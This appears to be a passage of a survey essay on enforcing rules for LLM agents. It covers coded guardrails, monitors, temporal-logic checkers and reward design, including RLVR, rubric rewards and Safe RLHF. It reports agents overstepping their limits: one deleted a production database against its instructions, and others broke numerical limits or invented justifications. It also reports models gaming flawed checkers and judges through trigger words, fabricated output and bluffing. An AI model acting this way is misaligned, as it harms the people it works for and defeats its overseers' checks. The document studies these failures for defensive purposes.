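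Even a precise rule can lose part of its meaning when a developer turns it into code. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present Agent-C, a system that checks each tool call against formal rules before it runs. In one example, a shop's policy is that a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Their coded version allows a refund if the payment method matches the one on the order or if its identifier contains the text "gift_card". They describe this as a faithful translation, but the second condition doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer. The refund tool may well reject a card that doesn't exist, so the gap may do no harm in practice.

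Anyone who compares the coded rule with the policy can spot this kind of mistake and fix it with one line of code. With a learned judge, the company would have to find the mistake by testing, and retraining the judge to fix it could introduce others.

### Agents that break rules a program could check

Even when a rule is clear enough to code, putting it in the agent's instructions may not be enough. Pitis and colleagues describe an incident from April 2026 in which a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a firm's production database, even though its instructions forbade destructive operations.

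Ling, Han and Wang (2026) tested this more systematically in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*. They gave eight language models simulated jobs such as managing a fund, setting wages and pricing deliveries. About a third of their 828 cases involve a numerical limit, which a program can check by reading one number in the agent's tool call. The models broke such limits in 2.7 to 54.6 percent of the actions they took, excluding cases in which the agent did nothing.

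Ling and colleagues also varied the source of the pressure to break the rule. In some cases the agent only had a target to meet, in others the user asked it to break the rule, and in others someone else in the simulation, such as a manager, pushed it to do so. The table gives the lowest and highest violation rates among the eight models.

| Limit | Only a target | User asks for a violation | Someone else pushes for it |
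|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum share of a fund in one risky asset | 2–94% | 0% | 0–81% |
| Minimum wage | 0–25% | 44–100% | 0–77% |
| Maximum price in an emergency | 11–98% | 6–100% | 0–100% |

Ling and colleagues highlight the first row, which covers the trade limit. Every model refused when a user openly asked for a trade above the limit, but GPT-5.4 mini exceeded it in 92 percent of its actions when given only a return target. A test that used only malicious requests would have rated that model as perfectly safe. For the minimum wage, however, open requests were the most effective way to get models to break the rule, so a developer can't assume that either kind of pressure is always the worst case.

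In a longer test, the agents made decisions over 30 periods, and the target rose every ten periods. In the fund task, all eight models kept to the limit for the first ten periods. The target then went up beyond what any permitted trade could achieve. The agents could have obeyed the limit and missed the target, but the average violation rate rose from 0 to 87.5 percent. When the target stayed the same throughout, no model broke the limit. In the wage task, the final target was 2,200 yuan a month, below the legal minimum of 2,320, and five of the eight models went below the minimum.

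Some of these models were small or already old. Two of the stronger ones, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, broke numerical limits in only about 3 percent of their actions, and newer models may do better still. But such improvement hardly matters for rules of this kind, because the program that scored the wage cases only compared the wage in each tool call with 2,320. Running the same comparison before each call would have blocked every illegal wage.

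### What happens when code enforces the rules

In their third study, Hong and colleagues ran the same agents with and without guardrails. The agents had the full rules in their instructions both times.

| Test | Model | Runs with a violation, no guardrails | Task success, no guardrails | Task success, guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
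| CAR-bench | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench, user tries to cause violations | GPT-5 | 62% | – | – |

With guardrails, the violation rate was zero in every test by design, because the same checks that counted violations without guardrails blocked them here. The rate also covers only the coded rules, so making up a flight time would not have counted as a violation. CAR-bench's own score for following the rules rose from 0.83 to 0.97. This score is a somewhat separate measure because it relies partly on a language model as judge.

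The violation rates without guardrails may be slightly too high. Some checks need information that the plain tools don't take as input, such as the ID of the customer who wants to cancel. The researchers asked the agent for this information separately and counted a violation if it couldn't answer, even though it may have cancelled the right person's ticket in a few of those runs.

Task success rose in every comparison, although only the improvements on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench were statistically significant. This is the more interesting result, because developers often worry that guardrails will stop an agent from doing its job. Hong and colleagues offer a plausible explanation from reading the logs. When a call is blocked, the agent receives an error message naming the broken rule and tries something else. Without the block, it would have finished the task wrongly.

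Kamath and colleagues got similar results with Agent-C on retail and airline tasks. The share of runs that followed the rules rose from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5, and task success rose by about four percentage points for both. The two teams used related versions of the same benchmark, so their results are not fully independent.

Kamath and colleagues also give an example in which a learned judge allowed a violation of a simple ordering rule. A customer wanted to return a camera, and the agent looked up the order and read out its details before confirming who the customer was. Agent-C's rule blocks the lookup unless an earlier call has identified the customer and the order belongs to that customer's account.

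### Why actions are easier to check than text

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) analyzes the difference between checking a refund and checking a reply mathematically. It defines a policy as a set of forbidden outputs. A guard is a program that reads a prompt and an output and always either blocks or passes the output. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes all others. A policy is decidable if some program, given any text, always finishes and correctly determines whether the text is forbidden.

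Their main theorem is that if a model can produce every finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. If the policy is decidable, the guard can run the program that decides it. Conversely, an exact guard makes the policy decidable, because it can be used to determine whether any text w is forbidden. The procedure tries every combination of prompt and random seed until the model produces w, which must happen eventually because the model can produce every text. It then gives the guard w and the prompt that produced it, and the guard's verdict is correct because the guard is exact.

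For an undecidable policy, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, a list of exceptions could correct them and make it exact, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. A guard that blocks everything forbidden therefore also blocks infinitely many acceptable texts.

A guard can always determine whether text contains a banned phrase, but it can't always determine whether an agent has broken a rule against writing programs that would issue a refund above $500 when run. For example, a program might run a long calculation and issue a $612 refund if the calculation ever finishes. To judge the program from its text, the guard would have to determine whether the calculation finishes. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can solve in every case.

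Amer and colleagues contrast guards with monitors, which watch a program while it runs and can stop it before each action. A monitor doesn't have to predict whether the program will issue the refund, because it can let the calculation run and block the refund if the program attempts it. A monitor can exactly enforce a ban on listed actions, provided that it can see and stop every action. This advantage disappears when the violation consists of delivering a text. The monitor then has to judge the text before it goes out, which is the same problem a guard has.

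The theorem limits real filters less than its title suggests, and Amer and colleagues are careful about this. Real models have a maximum output length, so they can produce only finitely many texts. Every finite set is decidable, so an exact guard exists for such a model, if only as an impossibly large table. For an undecidable policy, no single procedure can build the right table for every maximum length, but that doesn't rule out building the table for a particular length.

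A guard can be wrong about infinitely many texts and still make mistakes very rarely in use. Suppose a list of texts covers 99.9 percent of what a model produces, and a guard passes only the acceptable texts on that list. It never lets a forbidden text through, and it blocks an acceptable one less than 0.1 percent of the time. However, building this guard requires knowing the correct verdict for every text on the list.

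As with learned judges, a low average error does not protect against attackers. If 1 percent of uses are attacks, 10 percent of those attacks succeed and each success costs $10,000, the expected loss is at least $10 per use.

Humiliation is hard to check because the company's two managers disagree about which replies are humiliating, not because the question is undecidable. If one manager could label every possible reply of up to 500 words, the result would be a finite list, and a program could check replies against it. The other manager would write a different list. The theorem takes the set of forbidden outputs as given, so it doesn't help the company choose between the two lists.

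### Letting a model label events and logic judge them

Many rules for agents combine a condition that requires interpreting the conversation with a precise condition about order. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must warmly greet the customer and state its identification number before discussing anything else. A program can check the order exactly, but it first needs a judgment of whether the greeting was warm.

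Their system, TRAC, uses a labelling function, usually a language model, to read each step of the conversation and report which facts are true. The rule itself is a formula in linear temporal logic, the notation used for the water tank. After each step, TRAC rewrites the formula into one that the rest of the conversation must satisfy.

One example is a rule that the agent must not ship a product before the customer has paid. Until the label "paid" or "shipped" appears, the rule stays unchanged. If "paid" appears first, nothing is left to check, and TRAC reports that the conversation satisfies the rule. If "shipped" appears first, no later step can undo the violation, so TRAC reports it and lists the steps that led to it.

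Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's verdicts are sound. If it reports a violation, no continuation of the conversation could satisfy the rule, and if it reports that the rule is satisfied, no continuation could break it. The theorem assumes that the labelling function never reports a false fact or leaves out a relevant one. If the customer writes "I've sent the money" and the labeller wrongly reports a confirmed payment, TRAC treats the rule as satisfied for good, and the company can ship the product without being paid. Partly because labels can be wrong, Alamdari and colleagues also built a version that restarts the rule after each verdict.

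They tested that version on the logs of language-model agents in three simulations, where the agents delivered packages by truck, cooked meals and did simple science experiments. A typical rule was that one package must arrive before another. They compared TRAC, using language models only to supply labels, with language models that judged whole logs directly. TRAC did best throughout, and even with a small model as labeller it found violations more reliably than the largest models did as judges. Giving the judges the correct labels did not reliably improve their results, so their errors probably came from tracking the order of events rather than recognizing the events.

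The labels themselves were far from perfect in one simulation:

| Simulation | Accuracy of the six labelling models |
|---|---|
| Truck deliveries | 77–79% |
| Cooking | 87–99% |
| Science experiments | 98–99% |

Even at 98 percent accuracy, the chance that 50 labels are all correct is only 36 percent if errors are independent. Many wrong labels don't matter, because a rule may not depend on them at that moment. This is probably why TRAC still did well on the truck logs. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled those logs no more accurately than a model with 7 billion parameters, so a stronger model would not necessarily fix the problem.

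The comparison somewhat favours TRAC. The "correct" verdicts came from TRAC itself, running on perfect labels that a program had extracted from the simulation, so a judge that read the English version of a rule differently from the formula would have counted as wrong. The judges were also models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at tracking the order of events. More importantly for the company, the tests used concrete facts, such as whether a package had arrived, and no labeller had to decide whether a greeting was warm.

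Someone also has to write the formulas, and there can be many. Pitis and colleagues, whose team overlaps with TRAC's, estimate that New York City's MyCity chatbot was subject to more than 2,000 distinct rules. They suggest using their small verifier as a fast labeller for TRAC. However, the verifier answers "not applicable" both when a question doesn't apply and when the log lacks the information to answer it. A monitor can ignore the first case but may need to pass the second to a person.

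*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to turn a written manual into formulas and test them on example cases. Another model labels requests and tool results while the agent works. In one example, a travel-booking agent may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat. Agents without a guardrail often invented an urgent reason. MENTOR extracts the reason from the original request before the agent acts, so a reason the agent invents later doesn't count. It also gives the agent its next step. With MENTOR, the share of retail tasks that GPT-5.4 mini completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 21 to 40 percent.

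Anand and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic translation may be wrong, especially for ambiguous rules, and that the labeller adds variability. MENTOR also does not check what the agent writes to people. "Urgent" is vague too, so two careful readers could disagree about whether it applies when an employee's manager would "really like" them there by Monday.

### When the facts themselves are vague

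*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses labels that are as vague as the rule itself. Its rules combine facts such as "the request is harmful" and "the response refuses". A language model gives each fact a probability, and the rules turn these into the probability of a violation, much as in the probabilistic shields for driving. If the result is above 0.5, the system refuses or rewrites the answer. The paper tests the system on 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble harmful ones.

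| Method | Harmful prompts answered (of 200) | Harmless prompts refused (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 44 | 5 |
| Rules in the model's instructions | 0 | 83 |
| Language model as judge | 12 | 13 |
| PL-Guard | 1 | 36 |

PL-Guard let through 11 fewer harmful answers than the judge but refused 23 more harmless prompts. Chatterji and colleagues reasonably argue that harmful answers are the worse mistake, but a stricter judge might have made a similar trade without using any logic. Splitting the facts more finely, from 4 to 16, reduced both kinds of error slightly, but splitting them into 24 didn't help further. Another language model labeled answers as harmful or as refusals, so differences of a few prompts don't mean much.

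Like Lyu and Rahmani's fixed rules, the logic makes individual decisions easier to audit but does not correct errors in the facts it starts from.

The company could use a hybrid for part of its problem by choosing facts that are easier to label than humiliation. For example, if a customer objects to the agent's tone, the company could require a person to take over before the agent replies again. Two managers would probably agree in most cases on whether a customer had objected, and code can enforce the handover exactly. The rule would not help customers who feel humiliated and stop writing without objecting.

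## Verifiable rewards and their extension to rubrics

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the results of a check as the training signal, so the check changes the model itself, whereas blocking a forbidden tool call does not. The model answers a question, a program tests the answer, and the result is the reward. For a maths problem, the program compares the final answer with a known solution. For a coding task, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers* that most open reasoning models now rely on this kind of training. Their survey covers 58 studies of what happens when the check is wrong.

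### From verdicts to training

A common training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the program gives each answer a reward r of 1 or 0. GRPO then compares each answer with its group:

advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

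Training requires checking every answer, so each check has to be fast. A run with 1,000 steps, 128 questions per step and eight answers per question requires about a million checks, which would take a person about 17,000 hours at one minute each.

The repetition also changes the effect of a checker's errors. When a filter screens replies, its blind spots matter only if a reply happens to fall into one or an attacker looks for them. In training, suppose all eight answers are wrong but the checker accepts one by mistake. That answer gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single right answer would have got. The model then becomes more likely to repeat whatever caused the mistake, which earns more reward and strengthens the habit. This is one form of reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality it should measure does not. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu,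 Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge's errors only add noise when it grades a fixed set of answers, but a systematic error in training becomes an incentive.

A program does not rule this out, because it can test the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark on which models had to find a general rule that explains why some examples belong to a category and others do not. The checker was exact, but it tested only whether the answer gave each example the right label, not whether it stated a general rule. Trained models learned to list the labels one by one without finding any rule, and one model did so on up to 74 percent of the hard tasks.

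### When a check can confirm only one answer

Some questions have one answer that a program can confirm and another that it can't. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked models whether a Python function was correct. A model that answers "buggy" can supply an input on which the function fails, and a program can confirm the failure. No number of tests can confirm "correct" in general, so a model can bluff by calling a buggy function correct.

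Suppose the reward pays b for "correct" without checking it, and r for "buggy" with an input that works. If the model finds such an input with probability p, trying earns p × r on average when the function is buggy, while bluffing earns b. Trying pays better when:

p × r / b > 1

One of their code models started with p = 0.735, so r had to be more than about 1.36 times b. In tests on logic puzzles, code and school maths, no run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. Some runs with a ratio slightly below 1 also stayed honest, because training improved the model's attempts before bluffing became dominant.

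Rewarding the confirmable answer much more caused the opposite problem. At a reward ratio of 3, the two code models classified only 45 and 52 percent of correct functions as correct. The company could have the same problem if it trained its own judge this way, because a judge can quote an insult to support the verdict "humiliating" but has no comparable evidence that a reply is harmless.

### Random errors mostly slow training

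How much harm wrong verdicts do in training depends largely on whether the model can learn to cause them.

Suppose the checker's errors are random, so that they depend only on whether an answer is right. A miss then gives reward to a wrong answer, and a false alarm denies it to a right one. (Papers on RLVR call a miss a false positive, because the checker has said yes.) On average, right answers earn more than wrong ones by:

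J = 1 − miss rate − false alarm rate

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this number to derive how the share of wrong answers, w, changes during training with GRPO:

dw/dt = −η × (J / σ) × w² × (1 − w)²

η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. All the other terms are positive, so the sign of J determines the outcome. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative, and at zero nothing changes. While J is positive, errors affect only how fast the wrong answers die out. This assumes that the model gives some right answers to begin with, because training can't reinforce an answer that never appears.

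The earlier judge, whose flags were right only a third of the time, has a miss rate of 5 percent and a false alarm rate of 2 percent, which give it a J of 0.93. J does not depend on how common harm is, so the judge would still be a very good source of reward, provided its errors were random.

The speed matters more for rare violations. Late in training, the equation implies that w shrinks as 1/t² without false alarms, but only as 1/t if there are any false alarms. Cutting the remaining wrong answers to a tenth then takes ten times as many steps with false alarms, compared with about three times as many without them.

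Experiments with random errors mostly agree with the theory, but real training runs end before the slower ones catch up. In Rad and colleagues' tests on Python tasks, as Gupta and Joshi report them, the final score was 20.8 with an error-free check, but at J = 0.3 it fell to 16.0 when most errors were false alarms and 14.6 when most were misses. In another study in the survey, a model scored 76 percent on a maths test when trained without errors and 72 percent when the rewards for 40 percent of questions were reversed. A different model collapsed when only 30 percent were reversed, which the theory does not predict.

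### Systematic errors that training exploits

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task with an exact check, and introduced one kind of error into the check at a time. The table gives the percentage of new problems each model solved after training. Before training, the figures were 20.6 and 16.2, measured with the same sampling settings as in training.

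| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common maths format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

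Systematic false alarms did little damage, because the models learned to avoid the rejected format and then improved as usual. Systematic misses did much more damage. Models rewarded for "Certainly" began their answers with it and mostly kept calculating correctly, but they had little left to learn from once nearly every answer earned the reward. Models rewarded for "python" began to write Python code, made up its output and lost the ability to do the sums.

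The overall error rate would not have predicted this, because "Python" was rare at first and the check that ruined both models therefore started with few errors. An instruction-tuned model that never wrote the word trained as if the check were exact. In another test, Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right answer instead of both. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the results got worse, apparently because the models learned to estimate consistently too high or too low.

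Replacing the faulty check with the exact one at every tenth step was enough to fix most of the damage from "Certainly", but "python" required an exact check at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept using the trigger word and learned to combine it with correct sums. This fix is unavailable for humiliation, which has no exact check.

Learned judges have triggers that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to accept answers opening with a phrase that introduces reasoning. After one model was trained against this judge, 94 percent of its outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

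The company's two managers disagree mostly about particular kinds of reply, such as curt ones, so their disagreement is not random error. Its effect depends on how the company turns their opinions into rewards. If each verdict comes from one manager chosen at random, a curt reply that only one of them accepts gets the reward half the time, while a friendly reply gets it nearly always. Training should then favour the friendly reply, without the company having to decide which manager is right. But if the judge learns only from the more lenient manager, both replies get the full reward, and training doesn't discourage the curt one.

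### Rewards from a written rubric

For open-ended tasks, many developers now replace the single test with a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. A trained model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Suppose the company's rubric awards 3 points for stating when a refund will arrive, 2 for apologizing and 5 for not blaming the customer. A reply that gives the date and apologizes but blames the customer earns 5 of 10 points, a reward of 0.5.

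In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) measured how much of the improvement from such training is real. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical questions and another on science questions, each with one judge supplying the reward. A panel of three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics but did not influence training.

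They ran everything twice, once with a weak training judge and once with a strong one. When grading the untrained model, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria, while the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 percent in both fields.

With the weak judge, the training score rose steeply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. The share of these apparent gains that all three panel judges rejected, weighted by points, rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine.

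The wrong credits were of three kinds, each making up about a third:

- The judge accepted part of what a criterion required, such as a drug's dose when the criterion asked for the dose and the side effects.
- The judge treated something as stated that the answer only implied or left out.
- The judge accepted an answer that was on the right topic but did not make the required claim.

With the strong judge, the share of new credits that the panel rejected stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. The strong judge gave about a seventh as many wrong credits as the weak one, but the kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions.

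The panel also consists of language models, so it is an imperfect reference. Mahmoud and colleagues found that its members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with one another. The researchers trained only one model for each set-up, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

### When the rubric omits what matters

A more accurate judge can't correct a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance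 and 2.91 in conciseness.

The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. About 90 percent of the weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent was on things it should avoid or get right. During training, the share of the first kind of criteria that the model met rose from 28 to 43 percent, while the share of the second kind fell slightly. The model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Nobody retrained the model with a better-balanced rubric, so the evidence is only correlational. The explanation is plausible, though, because it is much easier to list what a good answer includes than to list every way an answer can mislead.

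The strong judge still helped. Compared with the weak one, it reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Scores on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, kept rising with the strong judge but peaked at step 200 and then fell with the weak one. However, HealthBench also relies on rubrics, and about three quarters of their weight is on things an answer should contain, so it may miss some of the same losses.

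A rule against humiliating the customer is a prohibition, and these rubrics gave prohibitions little weight. The company could add "does not humiliate the customer" as a criterion, but the judge would still have to decide what counts as humiliation. The company could instead list particular forms of humiliation, but the model would then have no incentive to avoid any that the list omitted.

### How soon a model finds a flaw

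Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to see when a model would start exploiting them. The judge gave extra points for certain words, kind wishes, a particular layout or self-praise. The researchers tested each bias on two kinds of task. The model began to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings, after 68 to 478 steps.

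The model learned to exploit a bias sooner when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers. On one set of tasks, the favoured words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, and the model was exploiting them by step 116. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the model took 478 steps to exploit it. With only six cases, the pattern could be a coincidence, but it is plausible because training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers that contain it. If the pattern holds, the company's agent would be more likely to learn apologies as a shortcut than self-praise. A check of the first few hundred steps could also miss a flaw that the model starts exploiting later.

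### Remedies for exploited judges

The simplest remedy is to vary the criteria during training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave out a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each step. They leave out the same ones for every answer to a prompt so that the scores remain comparable. A shortcut that satisfies only one criterion then earns nothing when that criterion is missing. They tracked quality with a stronger judge, but only in occasional tests because it cost 20 times as much as the training judge.

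Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked early and then fell, while the training judge's score on the medical test kept rising. A constant bias in either judge could not cause this, because it would shift the scores without changing their direction. The table gives the stronger judge's scores with and without 50 percent dropout.

| Test | Best score, no dropout | Best score, dropout | Average over steps 400–600, no dropout | Average over steps 400–600, dropout |
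|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Science | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. On the science test, the score fell by 16 points with dropout and 22 without it. A developer who can run the stronger judge every 20 steps could get much of the benefit by stopping at the peak. Dropout also can't add criteria missing from the rubric. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones gave a medical average of 27.0, worse than using no remedy.

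Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, instead add one criterion every 100 steps, with half the weight on the newest. Their judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compares pairs of answers rather than scoring each one. In creative writing, the trained model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, while training with a fixed rubric levelled off within a few hundred. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 70.5 percent of comparisons.

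Another approach is to use code for the requirements it can check and leave the rest to a learned judge. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, use language models to turn the checkable parts of a prompt, such as a word limit or a required phrase, into code. The judge grades the remaining requirements against a rubric and also gives an overall score. In a controlled test, a model's average over three benchmarks rose from 40.3 before training to 47.8 with the judge's scores alone, and to 49.9 when the code checks were added. The largest gain from the code was on a test of precise instructions, as one would expect, since the code cannot check whether an answer is true or kind.

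The reward averages the parts, so breaking an exact rule lowers it but doesn't reduce it to zero. If the three parts have equal weight, a reply that fails every code check but is otherwise perfect still gets two thirds of the maximum. Lowering the reward would be a poor substitute for blocking a refund that exceeds the company's limit.

Yu and colleagues apply the same division to each criterion in tasks about images. If a criterion has a definite answer, such as the time shown on a clock, a language model extracts the value from the response without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two values. A judge scores the other criteria. A response that fails any essential criterion gets zero reward. On ordinary responses, the program made little difference to accuracy (95.3 percent without it, 95.0 percent with it). With the program, the share of wrong credits fell from 21.2 to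 18.0 percent on responses designed to fool the system, and from 15.1 to 11.5 percent on responses that never gave a final answer. A test on ordinary responses alone would have missed this benefit. The remaining errors are possible because a language model still has to find the value in the text.

Developers can also correct the training signal for known error rates. Gupta and Joshi describe a method in which a small model rechecks about 10 percent of the answers that a program rejected, to estimate how many were right. With real checkers, this raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points. Such corrections assume that errors depend only on whether an answer is right. They failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, and nobody has tested them on errors that a model can learn to trigger.

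Retraining the judge on the tricks a model has found can work better against those errors. In one experiment, it prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge, but a new search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judges 9 to 31 percent of the time. Only seven of the 58 studies tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on a single task or a few models.

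The survey therefore recommends measuring a checker's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. To do this, the company would ask its managers to label fresh samples of replies as training proceeds, including many that the judge scored highly, because replies that exploit the judge would be among those.

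## Safe RLHF: training under a limit on a learned harm score

When a reward averages several criteria, a reply that breaks a rule can still get a high reward by doing well on the other criteria. Constrained reinforcement learning avoids this by training the agent to maximize reward while keeping a separate number, called the cost, below a limit. Safe RLHF applies this method to language models and uses a learned model to compute the cost.

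### A price on cost

Suppose the company lets its agent make goodwill payments to unhappy customers, but wants these to average no more than $20 per conversation. The reward is the customer's satisfaction rating, and the cost is the amount paid, which the company's records give exactly. A Markov decision process with a cost and a limit of this kind is a constrained Markov decision process. If J_R(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, J_C(π) its expected total cost and d the limit, the task is:

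maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The usual way to solve it is to turn the limit into a price. The agent maximizes

J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is never negative. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price, which rises while the average cost is above d and falls while it is below. Suppose λ is 0.03 rating points per dollar. A $10 credit that raises the rating by 0.5 points is worth giving, because it costs only 0.3 points. A $30 voucher that raises the rating by 0.6 points is not, because it costs 0.9. If the agent still spends more than $20 on average, λ goes up and more payments stop being worthwhile.

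Training adjusts the penalty weight on the harm score, so developers don't have to guess it in advance, but the policy and the weight can keep oscillating as each responds to the other. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that developers deploy the model from the last training step, so a guarantee about the average over all steps is often not enough. It changes how both the policy and the weight are updated to make the last model stable.

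### What a limit on the average allows

The agent could pay one customer $2,000 and the next 99 nothing. The average would be exactly $20, so the agent would be within the limit despite making one absurd payment, even with every payment measured correctly.

To rule out large payments, the company would need a different harm score, such as 1 for a conversation with a payment above $500 and 0 for any other, and would have to limit the average score to zero. These scores can't be negative, so they average zero only if no conversation breaks the rule. With a limit of 0.001, one conversation in 1,000 may break it. A language model gives almost any text some small probability, so training alone will rarely bring the average to exactly zero.

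Safe RLHF's harm scores can be negative, so even a limit of zero on the average score allows some harmful replies. For example, nine harmless replies that score −1 each and one harmful reply that scores 9 average zero.

### Learning the cost from human labels

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Each comparison has to cover both helpfulness and harm, which can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harm.

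In Safe RLHF, crowdworkers first labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separating the two questions raised agreement among crowdworkers only slightly, from 62 percent when they gave a single overall preference to 69 percent on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety.

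The helpfulness rankings train the reward model R, and the safety judgments train the cost model C. For each pair of answers, training tries to make this quantity small:

−log σ(C_w − C_l) − log σ(s_w × C_w) − log σ(s_l × C_l)

C_w is the score of the more harmful answer, and C_l is the score of the other. σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns a score into a number between 0 and 1, and s is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term pushes the more harmful answer's score above the other's. The other two terms make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe answers by pushing unsafe answers' scores above it and safe answers' scores below it.

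Dai and colleagues would have liked every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every answer a model might write, so they settled for a limit on the average:

maximize E[R(y, x)] subject to E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, E is the average over prompts and answers, and d sets how far below zero the average harm score must be. The constraint is weaker than the original goal partly because it limits only the average, so some answers may be harmful even if the learned judge scores every answer correctly.

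Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, and ran three rounds of training, each with new answers, labels, and reward and cost models. From the second round on, they also attacked the current model to find prompts it handled badly. On their evaluation prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent. The final model's Elo rating for helpfulness, computed from pairwise comparisons made by people, was 364 points higher than the original's, which corresponds to winning about 89 percent of comparisons between the two. They also tried seven fixed penalties in place of the adjustable multiplier, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

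This is good evidence that the method reduced harm, because people, not the cost model, judged the answers. However, the evidence comes from a weak model answering single questions rather than holding conversations. The result also shows that an imperfect cost model can still help. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds gave the right safety label 85.83 percent of the time and correctly picked the more harmful of two answers only 70.44 percent of the time.

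### A cost model that flags nearly everything

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) reports a far worse result for the Safe RLHF cost model. On 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF test data, the model flagged all 534 unsafe answers but also 422 of the 466 safe ones, a false alarm rate of 91 percent. Its overall accuracy was 57.8 percent, compared with 53.4 percent for flagging every answer.

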